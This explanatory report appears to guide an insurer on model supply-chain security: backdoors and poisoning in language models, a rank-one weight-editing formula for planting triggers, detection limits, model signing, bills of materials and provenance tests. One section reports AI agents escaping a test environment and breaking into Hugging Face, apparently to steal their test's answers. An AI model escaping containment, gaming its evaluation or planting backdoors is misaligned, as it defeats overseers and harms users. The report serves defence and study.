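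The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. Approving false claims is a more complicated behaviour, and it is still unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to teach it, or to poison a model much larger than 13 billion weights. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters.

An attacker with no access to the training can download the finished weights and edit them. Synacktiv, a security firm, describes the aim as adding one rule ("when you see trigger X, do Y") without breaking everything else. Some simple algebra shows why this is possible. Part of a language model multiplies a list of numbers *k*, which represents the text so far, by a table of weights *W*. Suppose that *k* represents the trigger, that it has length 1, and that the attacker wants the result to be *v*. The attacker replaces *W* with

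*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

With the new weights, the trigger gives *W*′*k* = *v*. For any input at right angles to *k*, the added term is zero, so the result does not change. Real inputs are rarely exactly at right angles to the trigger, so practical editing methods need further steps to limit side effects.

Security companies have recently shown that attacks on a model's weights can require only modest resources or small changes. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to plant a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the backdoor was triggered in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe attacked a built-in memory that some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, use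 to retrieve learned information. Their attack, BadEngram, changed about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights.

A backdoor's trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE describes planting the same backdoor in five open models, with one small fine-tune for each. The trigger was a concept that the model had to recognise from many small cues. AISLE acknowledges that such triggers are harder to train.

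All these companies were reporting their own experiments, and a security company benefits from an alarming result. The experiments show that someone with modest resources can plant a backdoor, but they provide less evidence about whether it would survive the supplier's own fine-tuning and compression. An older Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), suggests that it might. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

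Some hidden behaviour comes from the chat template rather than the weights. A chat template is a short piece of code, supplied with a model, that arranges a conversation into the layout used in training. In another study with Fujitsu, Pillar Security tested backdoors in these templates across 18 models and four programs for running models. This attack requires no training, but a template is readable text, so the supplier can compare it with the developer's original.

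Outside such demonstrations, nobody appears to have publicly documented a backdoor planted in the weights of a language model in real use. Some may have gone unnoticed, and criminals also have easier options. Someone who wants passwords can copy a model card and write a short script, as the Privacy Filter attacker did. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker with a particular target, such as one insurer's claims.

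### Why sample prompts miss the trigger

The list of 500 requests that the supplier might use to compare refusals would almost certainly not reveal a backdoor. Suppose that the trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million and a tester tries 10,000 random prompts. The chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − 0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need about 30 million prompts, which would take nearly a year at one per second. Even one in ten million is generous to the tester. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ sequences to choose from.

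Once the assistant is in use, the attacker can type the trigger into a claim form, so the trigger's rarity does not protect the insurer.

Ordinary tests are more likely to include a concept trigger than a specific trigger phrase. If a backdoor responds to claims from a certain town, a test on old claims might include some from that town. The tester would still have to notice that the answers for that town were worse than the rest, with no suspicious phrase to search for.

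Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance quoted by Help Net Security that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." They recommend establishing a file's origin first, using signatures where they exist. How much this helps against a backdoor depends on when it was inserted.

| How the backdoor got in | Result of comparing the file with the developer's published version |
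|---|---|
| Poisoned pre-training data | Match, because the developer unknowingly published the backdoor |
| Somebody edited the published model and uploaded it again | Mismatch |
| Poisoned examples in the supplier's fine-tuning data | Mismatch, but a fine-tuned model would not match anyway |

### Searching the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can look for traces of a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models. Because models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out phrases that might be triggers. It measures how each phrase affects the model's output and its attention, meaning which earlier words it draws on as it writes, and then ranks the phrases. An approximate match can be enough, because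 part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs the model file, so API customers cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that made the model give a different, plausible reason for approving each false claim would be harder to find. The insurer could ask its supplier to scan both the base model and the fine-tuned version, but a clean result would not prove that they have no backdoor.

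Detection also has theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient method (one whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem) can find certain backdoors. Their proof assumes an attacker who trains the model and hands it over, as a dishonest supplier could.

One of their constructions works for any model that sorts inputs into categories, such as one that approves or refuses claims. The attacker adds a component that treats parts of the input as a message and a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component reverses the decision, and otherwise the model behaves normally. Only the attacker has the secret key needed to make valid signatures, so a tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge one to find a case where the honest and backdoored models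 differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as online banking already does. But someone who examined the weights might notice the extra component.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for much simpler models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. Even an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor in these models. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly skewed distribution, and detecting the skew would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard, though nobody has proved it.

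The proof does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor was also much cruder than the kind in the proof, so the theorem is no reason to think that a scanner would miss it. But if the theorem's cryptographic assumptions are right, no efficient scanner can guarantee to find every backdoor in every type of model. The insurer should therefore limit the damage an undetected backdoor could do, for example by not letting the assistant pay claims on its own.

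### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of these checks rely on the hub to provide the file that its publisher uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out long tasks, broke into Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and they escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the hub's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test.

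The agents got in through a weakness similar to the one in pickle. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets. One dataset feature let the agents read files on the processing machine, including its secrets and access tokens, and another let them run code hidden in a template. From there they moved into the company's internal network.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It also said it had checked its published software and found it clean. According to the later timeline, the agents read five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

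The agents did reach some of Hugging Face's source-code repositories and obtain write permissions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, although the company found no unauthorised software change that shipped. Its controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still obtained one secret object containing 136 keys. Dubach does not specify whether the write permissions extended to hosted models. The agents were seeking information about a test, so the incident is poor evidence of how well the hub would withstand someone trying to alter a model.

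Hugging Face's finding seems credible for popular models. Outside forensic specialists worked on the investigation, and any of the thousands of people with older copies of those files could notice a change. For an obscure model, there may be no other copy to compare.

Who developed the model may also have affected the public reaction. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

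The break-in shows that a deployer may be getting the model file, its hash, the model card, the scan result and the download count all from Hugging Face. An attacker with enough control over the hub could falsify all of them together. A match between the downloaded file and the hash on the same page would then prove only that the download had worked. An independent reference could come from the developer's own website, a signature made with a key that the hub does not hold, or an earlier copy.

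If the insurer's supplier recorded the hash of its base model when it first downloaded the model, it could check in a few minutes whether the copy on Hugging Face has changed since. Without that hash or an old copy of the model, the supplier would need the developer's help or would have to rely on Hugging Face's assurance.

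## Signatures, bills of materials and records of origin

If the developer signed the base model, a supplier that never recorded the model's hash can check the signature instead. Even an attacker who controls the hub cannot forge that signature without the developer's key. Developers and suppliers can also sign statements about how they made or tested a model, but those statements are much harder to check.

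### How model signing works

A model usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, some settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and often a chat template. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry group, has a standard for signing the whole folder as one unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Signing and checking take five steps:

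1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, usually with a function called SHA-256.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the private key is not feasible.
4. The publisher puts the signature in a separate file beside the model, so the model itself does not change.
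5. Before loading the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

If *dᵢ* is the hash in the manifest for file *i*, and *Aᵢ* is the file that arrived, the check passes only if the signature is valid and *H*(*Aᵢ*) = *dᵢ* for every file. If someone edits only the chat template, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest, and the whole model fails the check.

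The check is quick. In *Modelstamp*, Dhekne (2026) measured a similar hash check at about 3.3 seconds for one gibibyte. At that speed, checking a 14-gigabyte model would take under a minute.

The recipient also has to know whose key made the signature. One solution is a certificate, in which a company such as DigiCert vouches that a key belongs to a particular publisher. Publishers can also vouch for their own keys, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this.

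With Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, publishers don't have to guard a key for years. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the model, and the signature is recorded in a public log. The log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. This hardly matters to the supplier, since a genuine copy is equally good from any hub.

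Anyone checking a Sigstore signature must state which identity they expect, because a signature can be valid no matter who made it. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter, for example, could have signed it as Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to look for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service.

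### What a valid signature proves to the insurer

If the developer signed the base model and the supplier checked the signature, the supplier knows that neither the hub nor anyone else in between has altered the files since the developer signed them.

A signature doesn't show what happened to a model before it was signed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the company signs its models just before publishing them, so a model tampered with between training and publication would still be signed. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, therefore recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that models be signed as early as possible and again at publication.

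The signature also does not show that the training data was safe. A developer that unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents would still sign it. Dhekne similarly points out that a file will keep passing a hash check if it was already malicious when somebody recorded its hash.

A signature does not show that a file is current. Dhekne's tool does not detect replay, in which an attacker restores an older model together with its genuine record. A signed model has the same weakness unless the supplier also checks the version.

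CoSAI's paper states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. CoSAI is less careful in its summary of the paper, which claims that automated verification "eliminates manual security reviews". Automated verification may eliminate reviews that only confirm where a file came from, but it can't eliminate those that check whether the assistant misreads flood exclusions.

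The developer's signature also does not cover the claims assistant, because the supplier has changed the weight files. The insurer needs the supplier's own signature on the version it shipped, and has to rely on the host to check that signature.

### Chaining signatures from the base model

CoSAI sets out three maturity levels for model signing. At the first level, basic artifact integrity, each publisher signs its own model and treats it as a sealed object. The supplier can check the base model and the host can check the assistant, but nothing connects the two signatures.

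The second level, signature chaining and lineage, links each version of a model to the one it was made from. The developer signs the base model, which has hash A. The supplier signs its fine-tuned version, hash B, along with a statement that it made B from A. The supplier then signs the compressed version, hash C, along with a statement that it made C from B. If a researcher later finds a backdoor in the base model, the insurer can search its records for A and learn that its assistant may be affected.

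This is useful, but the link from A to B is only the supplier's word. The developer's signature proves that A is genuine, while the supplier's proves that the supplier claims to have used it. A supplier that had quietly built on a cheaper model could name A anyway, and every signature in the chain would still be valid. (Comparing the models themselves can sometimes expose this.)

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model sign a manifest of everything used in the process, including the source weights, recipe, calibration data, computing environment and parts such as the tokenizer. Anyone who has those inputs can then check the link from B to C more directly, by redoing the compression and comparing hashes. Signing only the compressed file is not enough, because someone dishonest can put an equally valid signature on a backdoored file.

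Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories and found that the source weights and any calibration data were retrievable for 148, though none recorded the environment. Repeating the compression and getting an identical file does not show that the file is safe, because someone could have prepared the full-size weights to misbehave once compressed.

Adapters complicate the chain because the host combines them with a base model at run time. The host could load a properly signed adapter onto the wrong signed base, and both signatures would pass. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* therefore argues that verification must cover the base, the adapter and the link between them.

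At CoSAI's third level, the signed records also describe how the model was made and tested, and software uses them to decide whether the model may run.

### Attaching claims about data, code and tests

An attestation is a signed statement about how a model was made or tested. It includes the model's hash, so it applies only to that file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) divides the claims in attestations into two groups.

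Training claims cover the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and a record of the training run. Release claims are about using the model safely. They give the model's name, hash and file format, whether it comes with extra code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

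The supplier's refusal test could become an attestation of this kind, recording that the model with hash C refused 430 of the 500 requests. If the supplier retrains the model next spring, its hash will change and the old result will no longer match it. A PDF test report is not tied to a hash in this way, so a salesperson could keep sending it out for years after the model has changed.

Tan and colleagues propose putting a program called a promotion gate in front of any system that an organisation wants to protect. The gate checks the claims and scans the files, then admits, blocks or quarantines the model. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no named signer and comes in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so somebody can ask for a signature or a safer format.

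This is still a proposal. Tan and colleagues describe how they would test the gate but report no results, and they accept that subtle backdoors could get past it. A gate that required signatures would also have to quarantine most of what people download today, so users might switch it off.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

Attestations support individual claims, while an AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cyber security agency CISA said in 2023 that AI models and their dependencies, including data, belong in such lists.

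CISA and the cyber security agencies of the other G7 countries agreed on the contents in May 2026. Their guidance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) groups the fields into seven clusters. The last column of the table shows what the insurer's supplier might write.

| Cluster | Main fields | Possible entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author of the list, author's signature, date, version, which component derives from which | The supplier's name and signature |
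| System | Components, producer, version, data flows, use of data, intended application | Claims handling, with every outside service that receives customers' data |
| Models | Name, version, producer, lineage, known limitations, hash, training methods, licence | The base model, the fine-tuning on old claims, and hash C |
| Datasets | Content, origin, hash, sensitivity, licence | Past claims, including medical details |
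| Infrastructure | Software and hardware that the system needs | The host's software and GPUs |
| Security | Controls, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities | Filters and access rules |
| Performance | Security metrics and operational figures | Resistance to manipulation, and hours of downtime |

Lineage is probably the most valuable entry for the insurer, since it shows which model the supplier started from. If Composer 2 had launched with a list that included its lineage, users could have seen then that it was built on Kimi.

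The fields cover behaviour in less detail. A supplier can describe known limitations or link to a system card, but no field is specifically for refusal rates or unequal treatment. The working group considered a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own but left it out, partly because countries may address the matter differently.

The guidance is voluntary, and an author who lacks a model's file may enter its hash as unknown. A supplier that built on an API model could therefore follow the guidance and still leave the insurer unable to identify the exact version. The AI fields add to the general software fields in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The working group says that a list is not sufficient on its own, and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

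A bill of materials can also be correctly formatted but nearly empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 public models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The tool collects whatever the publisher has put on the model's page and scores the result out of 100.

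Every list contained the required fields, which do little more than identify the model. The fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were thin or missing, and many lists lacked even a meaningful description. An insurer that asks only whether its supplier has an AI bill of materials could get a truthful yes without learning anything about the model. However, the publishers did not write these lists, and some may hold better records that they do not post on the hub.

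IBM has gone further than most. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* announced machine-readable descriptions of the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets, and called them a first step towards a full bill of materials.

### Whether the trust only moves to the signer

With all of these records, a person who used to trust the file now trusts whoever signed a statement about it, and may be no better off. Outsiders can often check a signed statement about a program's source code by rebuilding the program, but they cannot retrain a typical commercial model to check a statement about its training.

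The objection is right about some claims and wrong about others, as the insurer's supplier shows:

| Signed claim | How someone could check it without trusting the supplier |
|---|---|
| This file has hash C | Compute the hash |
| We made C by compressing B | Redo the compression, given B and a full record of the settings |
| C refused 430 of 500 requests | Run the same requests again and expect a similar result |
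| We made B by training A on these 40,000 past claims | No direct way |

So the objection applies mainly to training. That is a serious gap, because poisoned data and biased examples enter there.

Some researchers want to use hardware to make training records more trustworthy. Erfan and colleagues describe systems such as Atlas and Laminator, in which a protected part of a computer keeps or signs the record of training. This would make it much harder for the supplier to lie about which files it used. But the insurer would have to trust the hardware maker instead, and the processor can record a dataset's hash without detecting that the dataset is full of wrongly refused claims.

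CoSAI answers the objection by arguing that a named signer can be held to account. It recommends a "claimant model", in which the user first decides whose statements to believe and then checks the signature. If a statement proves false, the user can stop trusting its signer.

The reply works for a supplier with a business to lose. The owner of an anonymous account on a model hub loses nothing by lying, because they can return under another name. The threat also works only if somebody discovers the lie, and it doesn't protect against honest mistakes. A supplier that trained on the dishonest garage's invoices without knowing they contained a trigger would sign a true statement about its data.

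In that last case, however, the record becomes valuable once the fraud is discovered. It gives the dataset's hash, so the supplier can find and withdraw every model it trained on those invoices. Without a record, somebody would have to work out from memory and old emails which customers were affected.

How a supplier marks its records matters in a dispute. Dhekne's tool offers an alternative to signing that needs less computation, in which both parties share a secret key and use it to mark their records. Either of them could have made the mark, so the supplier could plausibly deny having made a false statement. With an ordinary signature, only the supplier has the private key, so it would have to claim that somebody stole it.

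CoSAI's paper draws the strange conclusion that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This may mean that a developer can show that somebody else altered its model. A false signed statement would surely make the developer's position worse. The insurer should not rely too heavily on such statements in court, either. A law firm warns in an article on Mondaq that a vendor's own attestation may not be enough for high-stakes litigation, because nobody independent can verify it.

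### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA and IBM are the clearest examples of companies that sign models. NVIDIA says it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which would make NGC the first major hub to offer signatures. In a document on its security process, however, NVIDIA says only that it has "started signing" and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. The two statements may refer to different dates or different sets of models.

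NVIDIA's announcement illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, a model developed by Meta. Users check signatures in the catalogue against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid result shows that NVIDIA published this copy. Users have to rely on NVIDIA's assurance that the copy is a faithful version of what Meta released.

When IBM launched Granite 4.0, it said it had signed every version of the model on Hugging Face. IBM still describes signing in its instructions as an experimental feature that might change. From version 5.0, it uses a DigiCert certificate instead of a Sigstore identity, so customers that automated the old check have to set it up again.

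*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) provides the only available figure for Hugging Face as a whole. It found signed commits (signed changes to a repository's files) in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Only two verified organisations had any. The figure predates the OpenSSF standard and measures a different kind of signature, so today's rate could be much higher.

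Those older signatures were also hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's display of which signatures were valid. An attacker who controlled the site could presumably have changed that display.

Signing is far from universal in ordinary software either. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted 5.87 billion public code commits and found signatures on 17.59 per cent of them, with security-conscious and well-known programmers over-represented. A commit is much smaller than a model, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But most programmers still don't sign their code, even though tools for signing code have been available for far longer than tools for signing models.

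No hub appears to publish the share of its downloads that carry a signature, and nobody seems to have measured how often users check signatures. Indirect evidence suggests that few do. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found no recurring pattern in public code that compared a model's hash with a known value, which is easier than checking a signature. NVIDIA's software for running models compares the hashes of downloaded files automatically, but the company's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step that users take themselves.

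Signing models and checking signatures are more likely to spread if they are automatic. Google (2025) said it planned to build signing into uploads to model hubs and into training software. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a program that many hosts use to manage their machines. The add-on checks a model's signature before the model starts, but only for jobs that an engineer has labelled. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products. The insurer could ask for this check in its next contract with the supplier, which would then have to start signing its model and get the host to label the job.

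## Identifying a model when the records are missing

When a supplier publishes neither signatures nor a bill of materials, the origin of its model sometimes comes out by accident. Cursor launched its coding model, Composer 2, in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not name an outside base model. Journalists had little other information, and Techzine's *Cursor’s advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* originally called the model "proprietary". Techzine had to correct the article three days later.

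Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released in January. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours of Composer 2's launch, a developer called Fynn inspected responses from Cursor's servers and found the label "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, which Cursor had used to train the model further.

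Cursor quickly confirmed the finding, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, so the complaint was about disclosure.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing used to train the final model went into its base, Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported this as a quarter of the pre-training, which is a different claim. Techzine concluded that most of the model was not Cursor's own work. Robinson's figure doesn't settle whether that is right, because it measures training computing, not how much of Kimi's behaviour remained in the final model.

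Before Fynn's post, a customer could not have learned from the launch materials which developer's safety tests to look up. Finding the label was also lucky, because a server can send any label or none, and a supplier that wanted to hide a model's origin would remove it. By the time Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, on the same Kimi checkpoint, the origin was public knowledge, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) repeated the whole story.

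### Comparing two sets of weights

Someone who holds the weights of both models can compare them directly, without relying on a stray label. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool that the network equipment company released in April 2026, does this and can also compare one model with stored fingerprints of about 150 base models.

In the first stage, which takes milliseconds, the tool reads each model's settings file for details such as the number and size of the layers. If the two architectures are identical, or belong to the same family and have matching dimensions, the tool reports a "Confirmed Match" on that basis alone.

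This stage is also the least convincing part of the method. Cisco writes that a settings file cannot show whether somebody copied a model's weights or trained new ones. Two models trained independently from the same published design could therefore get a "Confirmed Match". Cisco reports that the tool correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, presumably because some detail in their settings differs. The tool can also show the weight scores, which are worth checking after a match at this stage.

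The second stage examines the weights themselves and takes five measurements:

- **Token similarities.** A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The tool picks a set of tokens and records how similar their lists are to one another.
- **Token sizes.** The tool records how large the numbers in those lists are overall, which partly reflects how common each word was in training.
- **Normalisation layers.** These small layers rescale numbers as they pass through the model, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
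- **Layer sizes.** The tool measures the overall size of the weights in each layer, from the first to the last.
- **Matching layers.** The tool compares layers at the same depth in the two models. Independently trained models should show almost no correlation.

A weighted average of the five gives a score from 0 to 1. The tool reports whether the models share a tokenizer but does not count this towards the score, because unrelated models often use the same one.

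Cisco tested the tool on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated pairs. With a cut-off of 0.70, it classified 96.4 per cent correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). It found every ordinary derivative, including fine-tuned and compressed versions. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. However, the reported precision of 98.1 per cent implies that one error was a false match between unrelated models.

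These results are probably a little optimistic. Cisco chose the test pairs and also used a set of 111 pairs to decide how much each measurement should count. If this was the same set, as the matching number suggests, the tool was partly tuned on the pairs used to test it. At a rate of one false match in 56, a search of 150 base models would produce two or three false leads, though the real number may be lower because Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs.

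### A test with a known error rate

Cisco based its cut-off of 0.70 on experience with particular models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how likely a resemblance would be if two models were unrelated.

One method of identifying a model relies on the fact that the order of its hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. If an engineer swapped unit 17 with unit 4,032 in the same layer, along with their connections, the model would give exactly the same answers.

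Before training, the developer fills a model with random numbers. If two models started from separate random numbers, unit 17 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in the other than to resemble any other unit there. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in their places, so unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy should still correspond to unit 17 in the original.

The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, then checks whether the pairs line up in the original order. In a layer with only five units, unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance once in 120 times (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). That gives a p-value of about 0.008, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated. Real layers have thousands of units and the test combines many layers, so the p-values for related models were too small for a computer's usual number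 format to store.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. After copying the weights for one of the models, Llemma, its developers had trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used in the original training. The test also found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2.

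The test also correctly found no sign of shared descent between two models trained separately with the same design and data, differing only in their random starting numbers and the order of the data. Cisco's first stage could wrongly confirm such a pair as related.

A dishonest supplier can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units, which takes almost no effort and does not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many models, each layer has two blocks of weights whose units must be in the same order for the model to work. The second test matches the units using each block separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units changes both matchings in the same way, so it does not affect whether they agree.

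This second test also worked when Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. However, it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee. Its scores behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models, but nobody has proved that they always will.

### What a match would tell the insurer

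The insurer's supplier could let a third party run these tests on its full-size weights and on the base model it says it used. If the supplier had secretly built on a cheaper, unrelated model, the tests would very probably show this.

A match would still leave some doubt, because the tests by Zhu and colleagues cannot distinguish a parent model from a sibling. If the supplier started from a version that a stranger had altered to stop refusing harmful requests, the tests would still find the supplier's model related to the developer's original, because the altered version and the original share an ancestor.

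The result also depends on what counts as a relative. Cisco's published definition of provenance counts distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, as descent. Zhu and colleagues treat a model distilled from another's outputs as independent, because it started from its own random numbers. Cisco's definition seems more useful to someone worried about backdoors, because distillation can pass some of them to the new model.

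Cisco recommends treating a pair of models as independent when the evidence is unclear, because a wrong match could lead to a false accusation of copying. That makes sense in a licensing dispute, but an insurer that has just heard of a backdoor in a popular base model would want to treat unclear pairs as related, at least until somebody had checked. Cisco also says that similarity alone does not establish descent, so its own tool can't settle the matter by itself. Establishing descent requires documents from the developer, a direct check of the model files or an authoritative outside analysis.

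| Change after somebody copies a model | Tests that use the weights | Tests that use only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Detect the copy | Usually detect the copy |
| Very long further training | Detected Llemma | May miss the copy |
| Shuffling the hidden units | Defeats the exact test by Zhu and colleagues, but not their second test | No effect, because the answers stay the same |
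| Removing layers or units | The second test found the surviving parts | May miss the copy |
| Distillation into a new model | Zhu and colleagues count the models as independent | May show a resemblance |

### Tests that use only the answers

Composer 2's customers could not have used any test that needs the model's weights, because Cursor kept them private. However, some of a model's ancestry also shows in its behaviour.

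Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, looked for traces of Alibaba's Qwen in NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to its documentation, NVIDIA trained some Nemotron models from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. A buyer who knows only that NVIDIA published a model could therefore be running a descendant of any of the three.

For each Nemotron model, they found its closest neighbours in a large catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. They did this once with Cisco's weight score and once with a fingerprint of behaviour developed by VAIL, a company that employs two of them. (The other two work for Cisco, so this is not an independent check of Cisco's tool.)

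| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected if neighbours were random | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods agree with the documents on average, but they are much less reliable for a single model. Among the models with Qwen weights, the share of Qwen models in the 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour ranged from 0 to 54 per cent, so at least one true descendant had none. The models with NVIDIA's own weights behaved somewhat more like Qwen than chance would predict. NVIDIA may have trained them partly on text generated by Qwen, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out other explanations.

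A more direct method appears in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. The tester sends the same short prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and compares only the first token of each answer. The prompts are random and hard to continue predictably, because almost every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. If *T* is the number of prompts, the similarity is

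*μ* = (number of prompts on which the first tokens match) / *T*

No fixed value of *μ* proves descent, since even unrelated models sometimes agree. Nikolić and colleagues therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated models, called controls. They report descent only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent than with any control.

Suppose the insurer's supplier claims to have built its own model, but the insurer suspects the model is a version of base model A. A tester sends 200 prompts. The supplier's model agrees with A on 90 of them and with the closest control on 60. It agrees with both on 40 prompts, which do not help to tell the two apart. That leaves 50 on which it agrees only with A and 20 on which it agrees only with the control.

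If the supplier's model were no closer to A than to the control, each of these 70 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of 50 or more heads in 70 tosses is about 0.0002. (The numbers are invented and the test is simplified.) If the other controls give similarly small p-values, the supplier needs to explain why its model is closer to A than to the controls.

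The calculation shows only that the model is unusually close to A, not that there is a 99.98 per cent probability that the supplier copied A. The two developers may have trained on similar text, or the tester may have chosen controls that are nothing like A, which would make almost any model similar to A appear to be derived from it.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest of which had only 4 billion weights. The method found 80 to 90 per cent of the true matches, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. That error rate seems too high for an accusation of dishonesty, but it is low enough for deciding which suppliers to question.

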